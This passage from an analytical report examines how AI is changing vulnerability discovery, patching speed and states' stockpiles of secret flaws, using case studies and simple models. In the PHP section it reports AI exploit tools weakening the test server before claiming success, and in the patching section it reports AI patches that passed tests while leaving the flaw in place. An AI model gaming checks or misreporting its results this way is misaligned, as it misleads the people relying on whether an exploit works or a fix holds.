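Outsiders could check part of Amazon's account too. Amazon didn't name the program in which the agents found a zero-day, but Reed identified it as MONAI Label from an advisory published by its maintainers. The advisory confirms that the flaw existed. We still depend on Amazon's reading of the logs for the claim that AI agents found it by themselves.

Not every security company exaggerates the role of AI. Recorded Future's *2026 State of Security* (2026), published in February, judged that 2025 was "not a breakout year" for AI-driven hacking and that most malware using AI was still at an early stage. Recorded Future sells information about threats, so it benefits from a reputation for separating hype from fact, and it based its judgment on its own rating scale. The judgment was reasonable for 2025, but it came before the Cairn attacks and exploit_agent.

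Claims about what a company did not find are the hardest to check. Anthropic reports that it found no malicious hacking with its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, and says their safeguards greatly reduce how much they can help with harmful tasks. The safeguards may well have worked, but Anthropic would report the same result if someone had misused the models undetected.

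## Do patches arrive before attackers?

Investigators usually discover an attack after the intruder has got in. A patch can keep the intruder out, but only if it is installed on the victim's machines before the attack.

Patching a flaw takes three steps, and any of them can take weeks. First, the software's maker writes a fix, which means understanding the mistake, changing the code and checking that nothing else breaks. The maker then releases the fix, sometimes on a fixed date each month. Finally, whoever runs the machine has to install it, which often means testing it first and sometimes means restarting a system that staff depend on.

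Releasing a patch also helps attackers. Until then, they have to find the flaw themselves or steal the details, but once the patch is out they can use it to locate the mistake, as exploit_agent did. A release therefore protects people who install it quickly and endangers those who don't. Cloud services partly avoid this problem because the provider can fix its own servers, often without announcing the flaw.

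### How fast attackers move

By Kutscher's figures, exploitation in 2025 began on average a week before the patch came out. A few very early exploits can produce that average even when defenders have some time to patch most flaws. For example, if attackers exploited nine of ten flaws five days after the patch and the tenth 115 days before it, the average would be seven days before the patch.

The figure also covers only the tiny minority of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. It mostly describes attackers who had little help from AI, since the models that write exploits well appeared in 2026.

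More recently, the security company CrowdStrike (2026) looked at the exploitation of flaws with published exploit code. In the first half of 2026, 88 percent of the exploitation it observed happened within 48 hours of the code's release. Two China-linked groups, which CrowdStrike calls VAULT PANDA and GENESIS PANDA, attacked within 24 hours.

The 48 hours start when exploit code is published, which can be long after the patch is released. An organisation that installed the patch in between would have been safe. CrowdStrike's announcement also counts the 24 hours from the release of exploit code in one place and from the flaw's disclosure in another. CrowdStrike sells protection against fast attackers, but its figures are plausible, because published code saves attackers most of the work of writing an exploit.

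The broadest count is in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026). These are its main figures, as reported by Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, and Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*:

| | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
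| Exploited flaws | 127 | 141 |
| Exploited flaws per month | 10.5 | 18 |
| Exploited zero-days per month | 8 | 11 |
| Exploited flaws that Google rates high risk | 28 | 75 |

If we subtract the zero-days, exploited n-days rose from about 2.5 a month to about seven. Google attributes the increase to the rapid use of high-risk flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days" (Greig, 2026, *Google*). Its researchers raise the possibility that attackers find it easier to use AI to study patches and published exploit code than to discover new flaws.

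*Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, compared with a monthly average of eight in 2025. The increase looks much less alarming when averaged over the first eight months of 2026, which had about 11 zero-days a month, or 88 in total. The seven months before August averaged about nine, barely more than in 2025. August could have been the start of a steep rise or just a bad month.

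Even so, 2026 will probably set a record for exploited zero-days. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 100 in 2023, the highest number so far, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. About 13 more in the last four months of 2026 would pass the 2023 total. These counts leave out every zero-day that a state used without anyone noticing.

Google saw attackers exploit only 0.23 percent of the flaws disclosed in 2026. They may still exploit others, since the flaws disclosed in August had been public for only a few weeks. If defenders knew which flaws attackers would choose, they could patch only those. They do know that edge and security appliances are at particular risk. These appliances accounted for 14 percent of the flaws exploited between January and August, and BRICKSTORM's operators hid in this kind of equipment.

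When defenders use AI to find a flaw, announcing it can start a race to fix it before attackers exploit it. An AI research agent called Hacktron found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's software for controlling computers remotely. One group of attackers exploited the flaw within four days of its becoming public in February 2026, and five more groups followed within the week. The attackers stole data and installed further malware. The flaw would have been dangerous even if Hacktron had never found it, but the announcement gave these groups information they could use and left customers only a few days to react.

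### The PHP flaws

In October 2026, two flaws in PHP threatened a large part of the web. The programming language runs some 70 percent of websites, according to *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026). Researchers had found several worrying bugs in PHP in 2024, but the bugs went unfixed because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 a team at Calif, a security company, used AI to develop working exploits. The work took two weeks, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*.

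*PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, the company behind the model, said frontier AI had found the problem before attackers did. According to Whittaker, however, people had already found some of the bugs, and AI mainly showed that they were dangerous.

Maintainers have to decide which bugs to fix first, and they often postpone those that nobody knows how to exploit. Attackers may now be able to exploit a bug that nobody knew how to exploit in 2024, so maintainers may need to revisit some of those decisions.

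Calif told the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, and months of coordinated disclosure followed. The largest web hosts received the fixes before the public release on 21 October. The secret was mostly kept, and the mass hacking Whittaker had expected didn't happen, at least at first.

But some attackers seem to have known early. Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws on 17 October, four days before the release, but couldn't tell whether it would have worked on a real system (EconoTimes, *PHP Patched Two Critical Flaws Amid AI Research and Exploit Attempts*, 2026). Several security companies saw such attempts before the release, according to Arghire's *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (2026). Whittaker suggests that skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws independently. OpenAI's claim is hard to verify because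 an attacker who found the flaws earlier and used them sparingly might have gone unnoticed.

After the release, people posted large numbers of supposed exploits online, and most didn't work. Markovic writes that Google complains of a flood of "LLM-generated exploits that are claimed to work but don't". In *There isn't an easy exploit for this PHP vulnerability*, the blogger Elias Taylor (2026) looked at the code that was public about ten hours after the announcement and wrote that there were "literally thousands" of purported exploits, none of which worked on a standard installation. In some cases, the AI had weakened the test server before reporting success.

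"Thousands" is probably an impression rather than a careful count, and someone may have succeeded later. Still, the first day is a useful counterexample to the idea that AI can turn any patch into an attack within hours, because Calif had shown that the flaws were exploitable and many people with good models tried to do the same. Whittaker thinks the difficulty of these flaws held back most attackers and that the next ones might be easier.

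InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators who spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the new version and how to tell whether it had been installed. At the end of October, millions of websites and servers were still unpatched.

### The backlog

Many flaws that AI has found have no patch yet. By 2 November, Anthropic's models had identified 37,966 candidate flaws in open-source software, and Anthropic had reported only 13 percent of them to maintainers. It knew of 629 patches, which covered 12 percent of the reported flaws and 1.7 percent of all the candidates.

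The Hacker News reported that there had been 97 patches by May. Maintainers therefore fixed about 530 more flaws in the next 164 days, or a little over three a day. At that rate, fixing the 4,458 reported flaws without a known patch would take almost four years. It will probably take less time, because some reports were only days or weeks old in November, some describe problems that maintainers won't consider worth fixing, and Anthropic may not know about every patch.

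Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) reports Anthropic's view that maintainers have become a major bottleneck. curl's maintainers are close to exhaustion, and Whittaker writes that the PHP Foundation is receiving more bug reports with about the same number of contributors. Anthropic has started working with Alpha-Omega, a project that supports open-source security, to help maintainers sort their reports.

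But maintainers can't be blamed for not acting on reports they haven't received, and in November 87 percent of the candidates had not reached them. Sending those candidates unchecked would mainly move the work of finding false alarms and duplicates from Anthropic to the maintainers.

Finders usually keep a flaw secret for 90 days or until a patch is available. If maintainers can't keep up, a finder must choose between publishing a flaw that has no fix and keeping it secret longer. Publishing helps attackers at once, while waiting gives them more time to find the flaw independently.

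Large companies have coped much better with the number of fixes. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Google* (2026) reports that Google, with the help of AI, fixed 1,072 security bugs in the two versions of its Chrome browser released in June, an average of 536 per version. The previous 23 versions fixed 1,036 in total, or about 45 each. Microsoft expects its monthly releases to keep growing for some time, and Oracle has moved to monthly patches for critical flaws.

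A Chrome version with 536 fixes is still one update for the user, and the browser normally downloads it automatically. An organisation that runs hundreds of products and tests each update before installing it has more work to do. The number of newly disclosed flaws across all software rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August.

The flaws that AI finds also tend to be more serious. Half of the flaws that Google thinks AI probably discovered could let an attacker run code on the victim's machine, compared with 26 percent of the others. Google attributes most of this difference to researchers choosing important systems for their AI agents to examine. Whatever the cause, the organisations that run those systems have more urgent patches to install.

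### Slow installation

Public data on how quickly organisations install patches are older. Verizon's 2025 *Data Breach Investigations Report* examined widely exploited flaws in edge devices and found that organisations had completely fixed only about 54 percent of them over the year, taking a median of 32 days. We might have expected faster patching, because edge devices are the equipment spies most like to target and attackers were already known to be using these flaws.

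Organizations delay patches for understandable reasons. A company can't easily restart its VPN appliance, and a faulty update could lock out everyone who works from home. Hospitals and power companies have machines that can stop only during planned maintenance. Some devices go unpatched because their owners don't know they have them.

Governments can require their own agencies to patch quickly. When CISA adds a flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities, as it did after the Cairn attacks, US civilian agencies must fix it by a set date. Most other organisations receive only advice. After the PHP release, CISA urged them to list their PHP systems and patch immediately, starting with internet-connected ones, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Assisted PHP Research Uncovers Flaws as Maintainers Triage Reports* (2026). A deadline would not have helped operators who didn't know whether their organisation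 used PHP.

### A head start for defenders

AI companies have tried to help defenders by giving them strong models first. Anthropic did this with Project Glasswing, and OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives selected defenders its GPT-5.5-Cyber model. Mozilla's results are good evidence that this can work. Mozilla fixed hundreds of bugs before the public could use Mythos Preview, and Firefox users received the fixes in an ordinary update.

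An organisation such as a hospital gains little from these programmes unless the maker of its software takes part. Participants also have to both find and fix flaws during the head start, because a flaw they have found but not fixed is still open when attackers get a similar model.

It is hard to say how long defenders' head start will last. GPT-5.5 completed AISI's The Last Ones within weeks of Mythos Preview, so Anthropic's lead over its closest competitor was short. But commercial models have filters, and the open-weight model in ExploitGym was far behind. The head start will probably last until someone releases an open-weight model of similar strength or attackers find a reliable way to misuse a commercial one.

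deSouza (2026), in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, takes a longer view. deSouza, who is responsible for security products at Google Cloud, expects code to become harder to exploit than ever once programmers use such models while they write it. Until then, deSouza sees "a critical window of risk". That seems right for new software. Old appliances whose makers no longer update them will stay vulnerable for as long as people keep using them.

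Defenders can also get early access to a patch, as the web hosts did with PHP. This protected a large share of websites before attackers could study the fix. Smaller hosts and everyone who ran their own server got the patch at the same time as the attackers.

Giving the patch to more organisations in advance would protect more machines but also make a leak more likely. If each organisation independently has a 0.5 percent chance of leaking the details, the chance of at least one leak is 22 percent with 50 organisations (1 − 0.995⁵⁰) and 63 percent with 200. The best number of recipients depends on how many machines each runs, so it makes sense to begin with the largest hosts.

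### Patches written by AI

If models can find flaws faster than people can fix them, one obvious response is to have models write the fixes too. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested this at the password-manager company 1Password by asking ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six serious, complicated flaws in real software. Depending on the trial, the model had one attempt, could try again after an automatic check, or could explore freely. Some of the instructions contained incomplete or incorrect information, as instructions from a hurried colleague might.

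Both models had a low success rate. A patch succeeded only if it blocked every known way to exploit the flaw without wrongly changing what the program did. Many patches blocked only some of these. Others added a check that passed the tests but left the underlying mistake in place, and some quietly changed how the program behaved. Mierczuk and colleagues conclude that highly automated patching is currently more likely to cause one of these problems than to fix the flaw.

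That conclusion seems too broad for a study of six flaws, which the researchers chose partly for their complexity. Instructions with deliberate errors would also mislead human programmers, and the study has no human comparison group. The research began in May 2026, and both companies have since released stronger models.

The systems in the AI Cyber Challenge did much better in 2025, patching about four fifths of the planted flaws they found. Those flaws were probably simpler, and the systems used older tools. Cloudflare's results with Mythos Preview's patches were mixed, falling somewhere in between.

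An incomplete security patch can be worse than a late one. Attackers can see from the patch which part of the code was faulty, and some may notice a way in that it didn't close, while users believe they are safe. A patch that breaks something delays later patches, because administrators who have had a bad experience will test the next update for longer before installing it.

AI can still save maintainers a lot of time by drafting patches, suggesting tests and looking for other places with the same mistake. But someone who knows the program has to review the result, and small projects lack such people. For now, AI will probably speed up patching most at companies like Google and Mozilla, which already have reviewers.

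### Counting exposed days

A simple model shows how much it would help to patch faster. Suppose a software maker releases a patch on day 0, and every 30 days, half of the remaining unpatched machines get it. The share still unpatched after *t* days is then 2^(−t/30).

A machine is exposed on any day when an exploit exists and it is unpatched. If the exploit appears on day *T*, the average number of exposed days per machine is the area under the curve from *T* onwards, or (30/ln 2) × 2^(−T/30). An exploit that appears on day 30 gives an average of 21.6 exposed days per machine. If AI helps attackers have it ready on day 1, the average almost doubles to 42.3.

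Defenders can cancel this out by halving their interval. If half of the remaining machines receive the patch every 15 days, an exploit on day 1 gives 20.7 exposed days. The table also includes an interval of three days, which might describe software that updates itself, and an exploit that appears a week before the patch:

| Exploit appears | 30-day interval | 15-day interval | 3-day interval |
|---|---|---|---|
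| Day 30 | 21.6 | 5.4 | Under 0.1 |
| Day 1 | 42.3 | 20.7 | 3.4 |
| 7 days before the patch | 50.3 | 28.6 | 11.3 |

Faster installation helps less when an exploit appears before the patch, because it can't shorten the exposure before the patch is released. With the three-day interval, that period accounts for seven of the 11.3 exposed days. Only finding the flaw or writing the fix sooner would shorten it.

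The model assumes that every machine has the same chance of receiving the patch each day and that all of them receive it eventually. Real organisations patch at very different speeds, and some machines never get patched. If a tenth of all machines never received the patch, they alone would add about 36 days to the average machine's exposure over the first year. In that case, finding the unpatched machines would help more than patching the rest faster.

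The total number of exposed days also doesn't count break-ins. It is a reasonable measure of the danger from criminals who continually scan the internet and attack any vulnerable machine they find, because a machine that is exposed for twice as long is roughly twice as likely to be found. It is a poor measure of the danger from a spy who wants one ministry's mail, because that spy can attack on the first day the exploit works.

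If the exploit is ready on day 1, the chance that the ministry's VPN appliance is still unpatched is 98 percent with the 30-day interval, 95 percent with the 15-day interval and 79 percent with the three-day interval. Halving the interval from 30 days to 15 therefore barely helps. To protect itself from a spy that fast, the ministry would have to patch within hours or make sure that someone who breaks into the appliance can't get much further.

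### Intruders who are already inside

A patch fixes a flaw but doesn't remove an intruder who has already used it. The intruder may have installed a backdoor or stolen passwords, which can still work after the flaw is fixed. Someone who patched PHP on a web server on 21 October would still have had to check whether an intruder had got in on the 17th.

This check is hardest on edge devices. Kutscher writes that BRICKSTORM routinely survives restarts and the usual attempts to clean a device. It runs in the device's memory, and such devices have little storage, so investigators find few traces. Intruders can also use a device's own functions to record the traffic that passes through it, including unencrypted passwords. Those passwords keep working until someone changes them, even if the owner patches or replaces the device.

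Installing a patch can make matters worse if the owner then stops looking for intruders. The administrator marks the flaw as fixed and the scanner shows the device as up to date, but an intruder who was already inside can keep reading the mail. If attackers exploited the flaw before the patch came out, an organisation that patched on the first day has as much reason to search for intruders as one that patched a month later.

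## Will AI use up the secret flaws states hold?

Nobody can patch a flaw that only a foreign intelligence service knows about. States find or buy such flaws and keep them until they need to break into a system. AI threatens these collections because it helps defenders find and fix flaws, any of which might be one that a state was saving.

### Who decides what stays secret

In the United States, agencies submit newly found flaws to the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), in which a board of officials decides whether to tell the software's maker. The White House published the rules in November 2017. The board includes intelligence and military agencies, which gain the most from secrecy, and departments such as Commerce and the Treasury, which have more reason to worry about American companies. Its members consider how useful the flaw is for spying, how many people use the software and how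 likely someone else is to find the flaw. If they keep it secret, they are supposed to reconsider a year later.

An agency may have bought a flaw under an agreement not to reveal it, which can limit what the board may decide. Outsiders also learn little about the results of the process. According to the first public figures, the government disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, ten of which had been through the process in an earlier year. It didn't publish how many it kept. The Benton Institute's *Malware Attacks Used by US Government Retain Potency for Many Years* mentions that some experts believe the government holds about 200.

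Since 1 September 2021, a Chinese rule has required companies to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of them, often long before a patch exists. The rule also bars researchers from giving unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the maker. Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in the Atlantic Council's *Sleight of Hand*, traced how the companies' reports reach a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, an intelligence service. The bureau can therefore learn of flaws early, though this doesn't prove that it uses them in attacks.

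Flaws obtained this way probably don't stay secret for long, because the maker knows about them too. But if Chinese companies use AI to find more flaws, the government will also receive more of them under the rule.

### How often does someone else find the same flaw?

The argument that AI will use up states' secret flaws starts from the chance that, in any given year, someone else will find such a flaw and report it. Defenders who search with AI find more flaws, which raises that chance and shortens the average time a flaw stays secret. The argument assumes that software contains a limited number of flaws, that different searchers find the same ones, that users install the fixes, and that programmers don't add new flaws as fast as others remove them.

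Two studies from 2017 show how often people rediscovered secret flaws before AI. RAND's researchers checked a private collection of 207 zero-days at regular intervals to see which had become public. They estimated that a median of 5.7 percent did so each year.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) found a higher rate in *Taking Stock*. Of the 2,679 mostly serious flaws they examined in Chrome, Firefox, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL, at least two independent parties had reported 340, or 12.7 percent. The rate was 21.9 percent for Android and 3.5 percent for OpenSSL, whose records were poor.

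An earlier version of Herr and colleagues' paper estimated a rediscovery rate of 15 to 20 percent a year and suggested that rediscovered flaws from the United States' secret stock might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use. They then noticed that some of Chrome's "duplicates" came from Google's own testing machines or from one person reporting twice, so they lowered the rate and dropped the claim about the American stock.

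The remaining gap between the studies exists mostly because they measured different things. RAND compared a collection built for hacking with what the public knew, while Herr and colleagues compared bug hunters with one another. Bug hunters often use similar tools on the same open-source programs. Herr and colleagues could count a second discovery only if someone reported it before the patch came out, so their rate might have been even higher with more time.

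Neither study measured how often two intelligence services hold the same secret flaw. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that critics of secrecy worry most about this overlap. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, someone from Exodus, a company that sells exploits, disputed RAND's long lifetime estimates for such flaws and put the average closer to one year.

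If a state loses a constant share *r* of its remaining flaws each year, it still has (1 − *r*)^*t* of them after *t* years:

| Lost each year | Source of the rate | Left after 3 years | Half are gone after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | RAND | 84% | 11.8 years |
| 12.7% | Herr and colleagues, all software | 67% | 5.1 years |
| 21.9% | Herr and colleagues, Android | 48% | 2.8 years |
| 50% | Invented for illustration | 12.5% | 1 year |

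No study has measured a loss of 50 percent a year. The 84 percent figure overstates how much of its collection the state would keep, because it accounts only for rediscovery. Software makers sometimes remove a flaw by accident while rewriting the code around it. RAND's average life of 6.9 years includes such cases and implies that about 65 percent of a collection survives for three years.

AI could quickly use up a state's easily found flaws but few of the others, so a single yearly rate can be misleading. At a constant 5.7 percent a year, a quarter of the flaws in RAND's collection would have lasted less than about five years, but a quarter actually lasted less than about a year and a half. Suppose a state holds 100 flaws, half of them easy for defenders' AI to find and half hard. Each year the AI finds 80 percent of the easy flaws that remain and 5 percent of the hard ones. The state has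 about 58 flaws left after one year and 43 after three, whereas extrapolating from the first year would predict only 19 after three.

### Do flaws run out?

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2005), Rescorla looked for signs that people were using up the supply of software flaws. If they were, discoveries in a generation of software should become rarer as it ages. Rescorla grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, from 1997 to 2000, and found a clear decline only for 1999. Even with assumptions that exaggerated the decline, finding half of the flaws would have taken roughly two and a half to three and a half years. The data were also consistent with no decline at all.

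Ozment and Schechter's *Milk or Wine* (2006) gives more reason for hope. It studied 7.5 years of OpenBSD and found strong statistical evidence that people were reporting fewer flaws in the system's oldest code over time. The decline was slow, since finding half of these flaws took at least 2.6 years. OpenBSD is also a favourable case, because its developers put unusual emphasis on security and had left 61 percent of the code unchanged.

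In 2026, Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. So when reports become rarer, finders may only be running out of flaws that their current methods can find. HackerOne's *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery* makes a similar point about how common flaws are: "The discovery rate sets the perceived density." The actual number matters because fixing one flaw makes a program noticeably safer if it has six, but makes almost no difference if it has 6,000.

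Programmers also keep adding flaws. Suppose they add 100 a year to a large program, and finders remove the remaining flaws at a rate of 20 percent a year. The number of flaws levels off at 500, where additions and removals balance. If AI doubles the removal rate, the number levels off at 250. The average flaw then lasts two and a half years instead of five, but the supply never runs out. For comparison, *The Scrutiny Gradient* (Bommarito, 2026) found that flaws in 22 basic Linux components had existed for a median of 4.7 years before someone fixed them.

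### Do different searchers find the same flaws?

The best evidence that different people find the same flaws comes from the maintainers of the Linux kernel. Willison (2026) quotes one of them, Willy Tarreau, who wrote that their private security list had received two or three reports a week about two years earlier and was now receiving five to ten a day. He said that most were correct, and that duplicate reports of bugs from different people now arrived daily, which had "never happened before".

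In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained of "enormous duplication" from people using the same tools, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*. The Linux kernel documentation now tells people to treat any bug found with AI as public, because several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, often on the same day. Tom's Hardware reports that Torvalds called these bugs "pretty much by definition not secret".

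Other projects have had mixed experiences with duplicate reports. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Bagnall, 2026) quotes Clemens Lang of the software company Red Hat, who saw independent groups using language models report the same flaw before its agreed publication date. But another participant in the same mailing-list discussion had reported about a dozen flaws to one major project, and nobody had called any of them a duplicate.

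Rival companies' models also find some of the same flaws. OpenAI says its Codex Security tool independently found faulty code matching four of the six flaws fixed in one update to dnsmasq, a widely used networking program. At least two of those four are also on Anthropic's list of flaws its own models found.

In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) checked Anthropic's public records on behalf of VulnCheck and found 18 flaws that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them. These made up 9 percent of the 202 fixed flaws in the records at the time, but less than 1 percent of the roughly 2,300 flaws Anthropic had reported. The 9 percent figure is probably too high, because a flaw someone else has already patched always counts as fixed, while most of the others were still waiting for a patch. The figure of less than 1 percent may be too low, because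 Anthropic hadn't yet revealed the details of most reported flaws.

Duplicates can also help estimate how many flaws there are. Suppose two people each find 100 flaws in a program, and 20 are the same. The second person found a fifth of the first person's flaws, so presumably also about a fifth of all flaws, which suggests a total of 500. If 60 were the same, the estimate would be 167. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. The estimate is too low if both people mostly find the easy flaws, as people with the same AI tool probably do. Tarreau didn't say what share of the reports were duplicates, so we can't do this calculation for Linux.

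A state and a defender may find the same flaws less often than two defenders would, because states can use private tools and stolen source code. But states can also use the same models as defenders. The blog flyingpenguin (2026), which is critical of Anthropic, reports that Niels Provos, who wrote the faulty OpenBSD code, reproduced Anthropic's find with publicly available models, including open-weight ones. Anthropic had already published the flaw, so he did not discover it independently. According to the blog, however, Provos also found new zero-days with Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the open-weight GLM 5.1.

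RAND's collection gives some idea of which secret flaws are most at risk. The largest group, 110 of the 207, involved memory corruption, which AI is good at finding. More than half of the flaws were in closed-source programs, which are harder for outsiders to search but not for their makers. Microsoft's products had 55 of the flaws, and Microsoft has both the source code and access to Mythos Preview.

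Attackers' more recent choices look different. *Don't Judge an AI-Discovered CVE by Its Category* (Verma, 2026) compared 186 flaws found by AI with 1,654 that attackers had exploits for. Memory corruption was six times as common among the AI-found flaws. If states' newer secret flaws are similar to the ones attackers had exploits for, many of the flaws that defenders' AI now finds may be of a kind that states rely on less.

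CyberScoop (2026) reports that, according to VulnCheck, attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 AI-found flaws in the first half of 2026. That 1.3 percent share was about the same as for all flaws, so there is no sign yet that AI is especially likely to find the flaws attackers use. But such counts miss flaws that states use without being noticed.

### Replacing lost secrets

After a state's secret flaw becomes known, the state can often keep using it against victims who patch late. CFR's *The Risks of Managing a Purchased Cyber Arsenal* notes that experienced military hackers and intelligence agencies still mainly use known exploits. They need secret flaws mostly for victims who patch quickly.

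States can also use AI to replace the flaws they lose. To maintain a stock of 200, a state that loses 5.7 percent a year has to find 11 or 12 new ones each year. If it loses 50 percent, it has to find 100. Finding 100 a year would once have required a very large team, but GTG-10007's search of network appliances produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. That rate seems achievable for a state, if enough of the flaws it finds work.

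A simple model shows what happens when both sides search faster. Suppose programmers add 100 flaws a year to the software a state cares about. Defenders find any given flaw at a rate of 0.2 a year, so it takes them five years on average, and they fix it at once. The state searches a quarter as effectively, at a rate of 0.05, so it is first to find 20 percent of the flaws (0.05/0.25). In the long run, the numbers settle at these values:

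| Who gets AI that searches five times as fast? | New secrets per year | Average time until defenders find them | Secrets held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20 | 5 years | 100 |
| Defenders only | 5 | 1 year | 5 |
| The state only | 56 | 5 years | 278 |
| Both | 20 | 1 year | 20 |

If both sides improve equally, the state still finds 20 new flaws a year, but each stays secret for only a fifth as long. The state therefore has far fewer flaws in reserve, but it can still start as many operations that need a new one.

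The change favours the state at first. When the faster models arrive, the software still contains 400 undiscovered flaws. The state finds about 66 of them in the first year, more than three times as many as before. Its stock of secret flaws shrinks slowly, to about 75 after one year and 32 after three.

In the model, defenders fix every flaw immediately, which is too favorable to them because most of the flaws Anthropic has reported still have no known patch. If fixing a flaw took an extra year, the state's secret flaws would remain usable for two years instead of one, and it would hold 40 of them instead of 20.

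A state that expects to lose its secret flaws soon has a reason to use them quickly. Its hackers might attack many organisations at once while an exploit still works, as criminals do, even though attacking more victims makes detection more likely. This would suit a state that wants large amounts of data. A state preparing for war might instead break in earlier, because it can keep its access after the flaw is fixed.

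A state could also hold several flaws for each important target, as Ablon suggests. If half of all held flaws are lost each year, each flaw has a 12.5 percent chance of surviving three years. If a state holds five flaws and their losses are independent, the chance that at least one survives is 49 percent (1 − 0.875⁵). But a single AI search of the product could find several, so the real chance is probably lower.

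### Should governments disclose more?

More frequent rediscovery strengthens the case for telling the maker about a flaw, because a secret flaw is then less useful to a government and an enemy is more likely to know of it too. But disclosure also leads to attacks, and Rescorla's paper gives a formula for weighing that harm. Let *p* be the probability that a malicious hacker would rediscover the flaw, *A* the harm from the secret attacks that would follow, and *B* the harm from the attacks that follow publication. Disclosure reduces the expected harm only if *p* × (*A* + *B*) > *B*.

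If secret attacks do a quarter as much harm as public ones, *p* has to be above 80 percent for disclosure to reduce harm. AI raises *p*, but it may also raise *B* by helping attackers turn patches into exploits. If *B* doubled, *p* would have to be above 89 percent. Faster patching would lower *B*, so governments that want to disclose more flaws should also help people install the fixes.

The formula leaves out theft, which can make keeping a flaw secret far more harmful. Herr and colleagues point to a group called the Shadow Brokers, which published stolen NSA hacking tools. One of the flaws those tools exploited helped make possible WannaCry, malware that spread around the world in 2017.

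Officials who have to guess how likely others are to find a secret flaw could now test this by having AI models look for it. If a publicly available model finds the flaw in a few hours, other governments can probably find it too. If the best models repeatedly fail, the flaw may stay secret longer, though perhaps only until the next model comes out.

### Does attack or defence gain more?

Lohn and Jackson tried to answer this question in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?* (2022), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They built mathematical models of phishing, the discovery of flaws, and the race between patches and exploits, then changed the inputs to represent better technology. In their models, better discovery could help attackers more than defenders. Automatic exploit writing also helped attackers more than automatic patch writing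 helped defenders, but installing patches faster could matter more than either.

That fits the opening phase of the race described above, when the state finds many more flaws than before. It also fits the backlog of AI-found flaws that still have no patch.

But a spy usually needs more than one flaw. CSET has also studied mathematically how the scale of attack and defence matters. To see why scale might matter, suppose a network has three layers of defence, and each attempt has a 10 percent chance of getting through each layer. One attempt in 1,000 gets through all three. An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 10 percent chance of success, and one who makes 10,000 is almost certain to succeed. With two more layers, the chance of success with 10,000 attempts falls to about 10 percent.

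This depends on the attacker having to start again after every failure. An attacker who can keep a foothold behind each layer needs only about ten attempts per layer, or 50 for all five, instead of an average of 100,000. AI agents that learn from failure could work this way. Lohn has since warned in an op-ed that layered defence may break down against adaptive attackers operating at large scale. If defenders noticed the intruder after the first layer, the attacker would have to start again, which would restore much of the protection.

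Other researchers doubt that AI will favor one side overall. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do, and examines how AI might change them. CSET's summary concludes that there is "no single answer". The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* argues that automation will probably help defenders more, because it makes attacks more efficient without making them more effective. That is reasonable if the goal is to win a war, but efficiency may help a great deal with espionage, such as stealing a ministry's mail.

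War on the Rocks advises governments to look for especially vulnerable targets instead of trying to work out an overall balance, and this approach is more useful for secret flaws. If a browser maker searches its code with AI and updates its users automatically, the flaws a state holds in that browser can become useless within months. But nobody will ever fix the flaws in an old VPN appliance whose maker has stopped releasing updates. Ablon calls such flaws "immortal", and defenders don't make the appliance any safer by finding them with AI.
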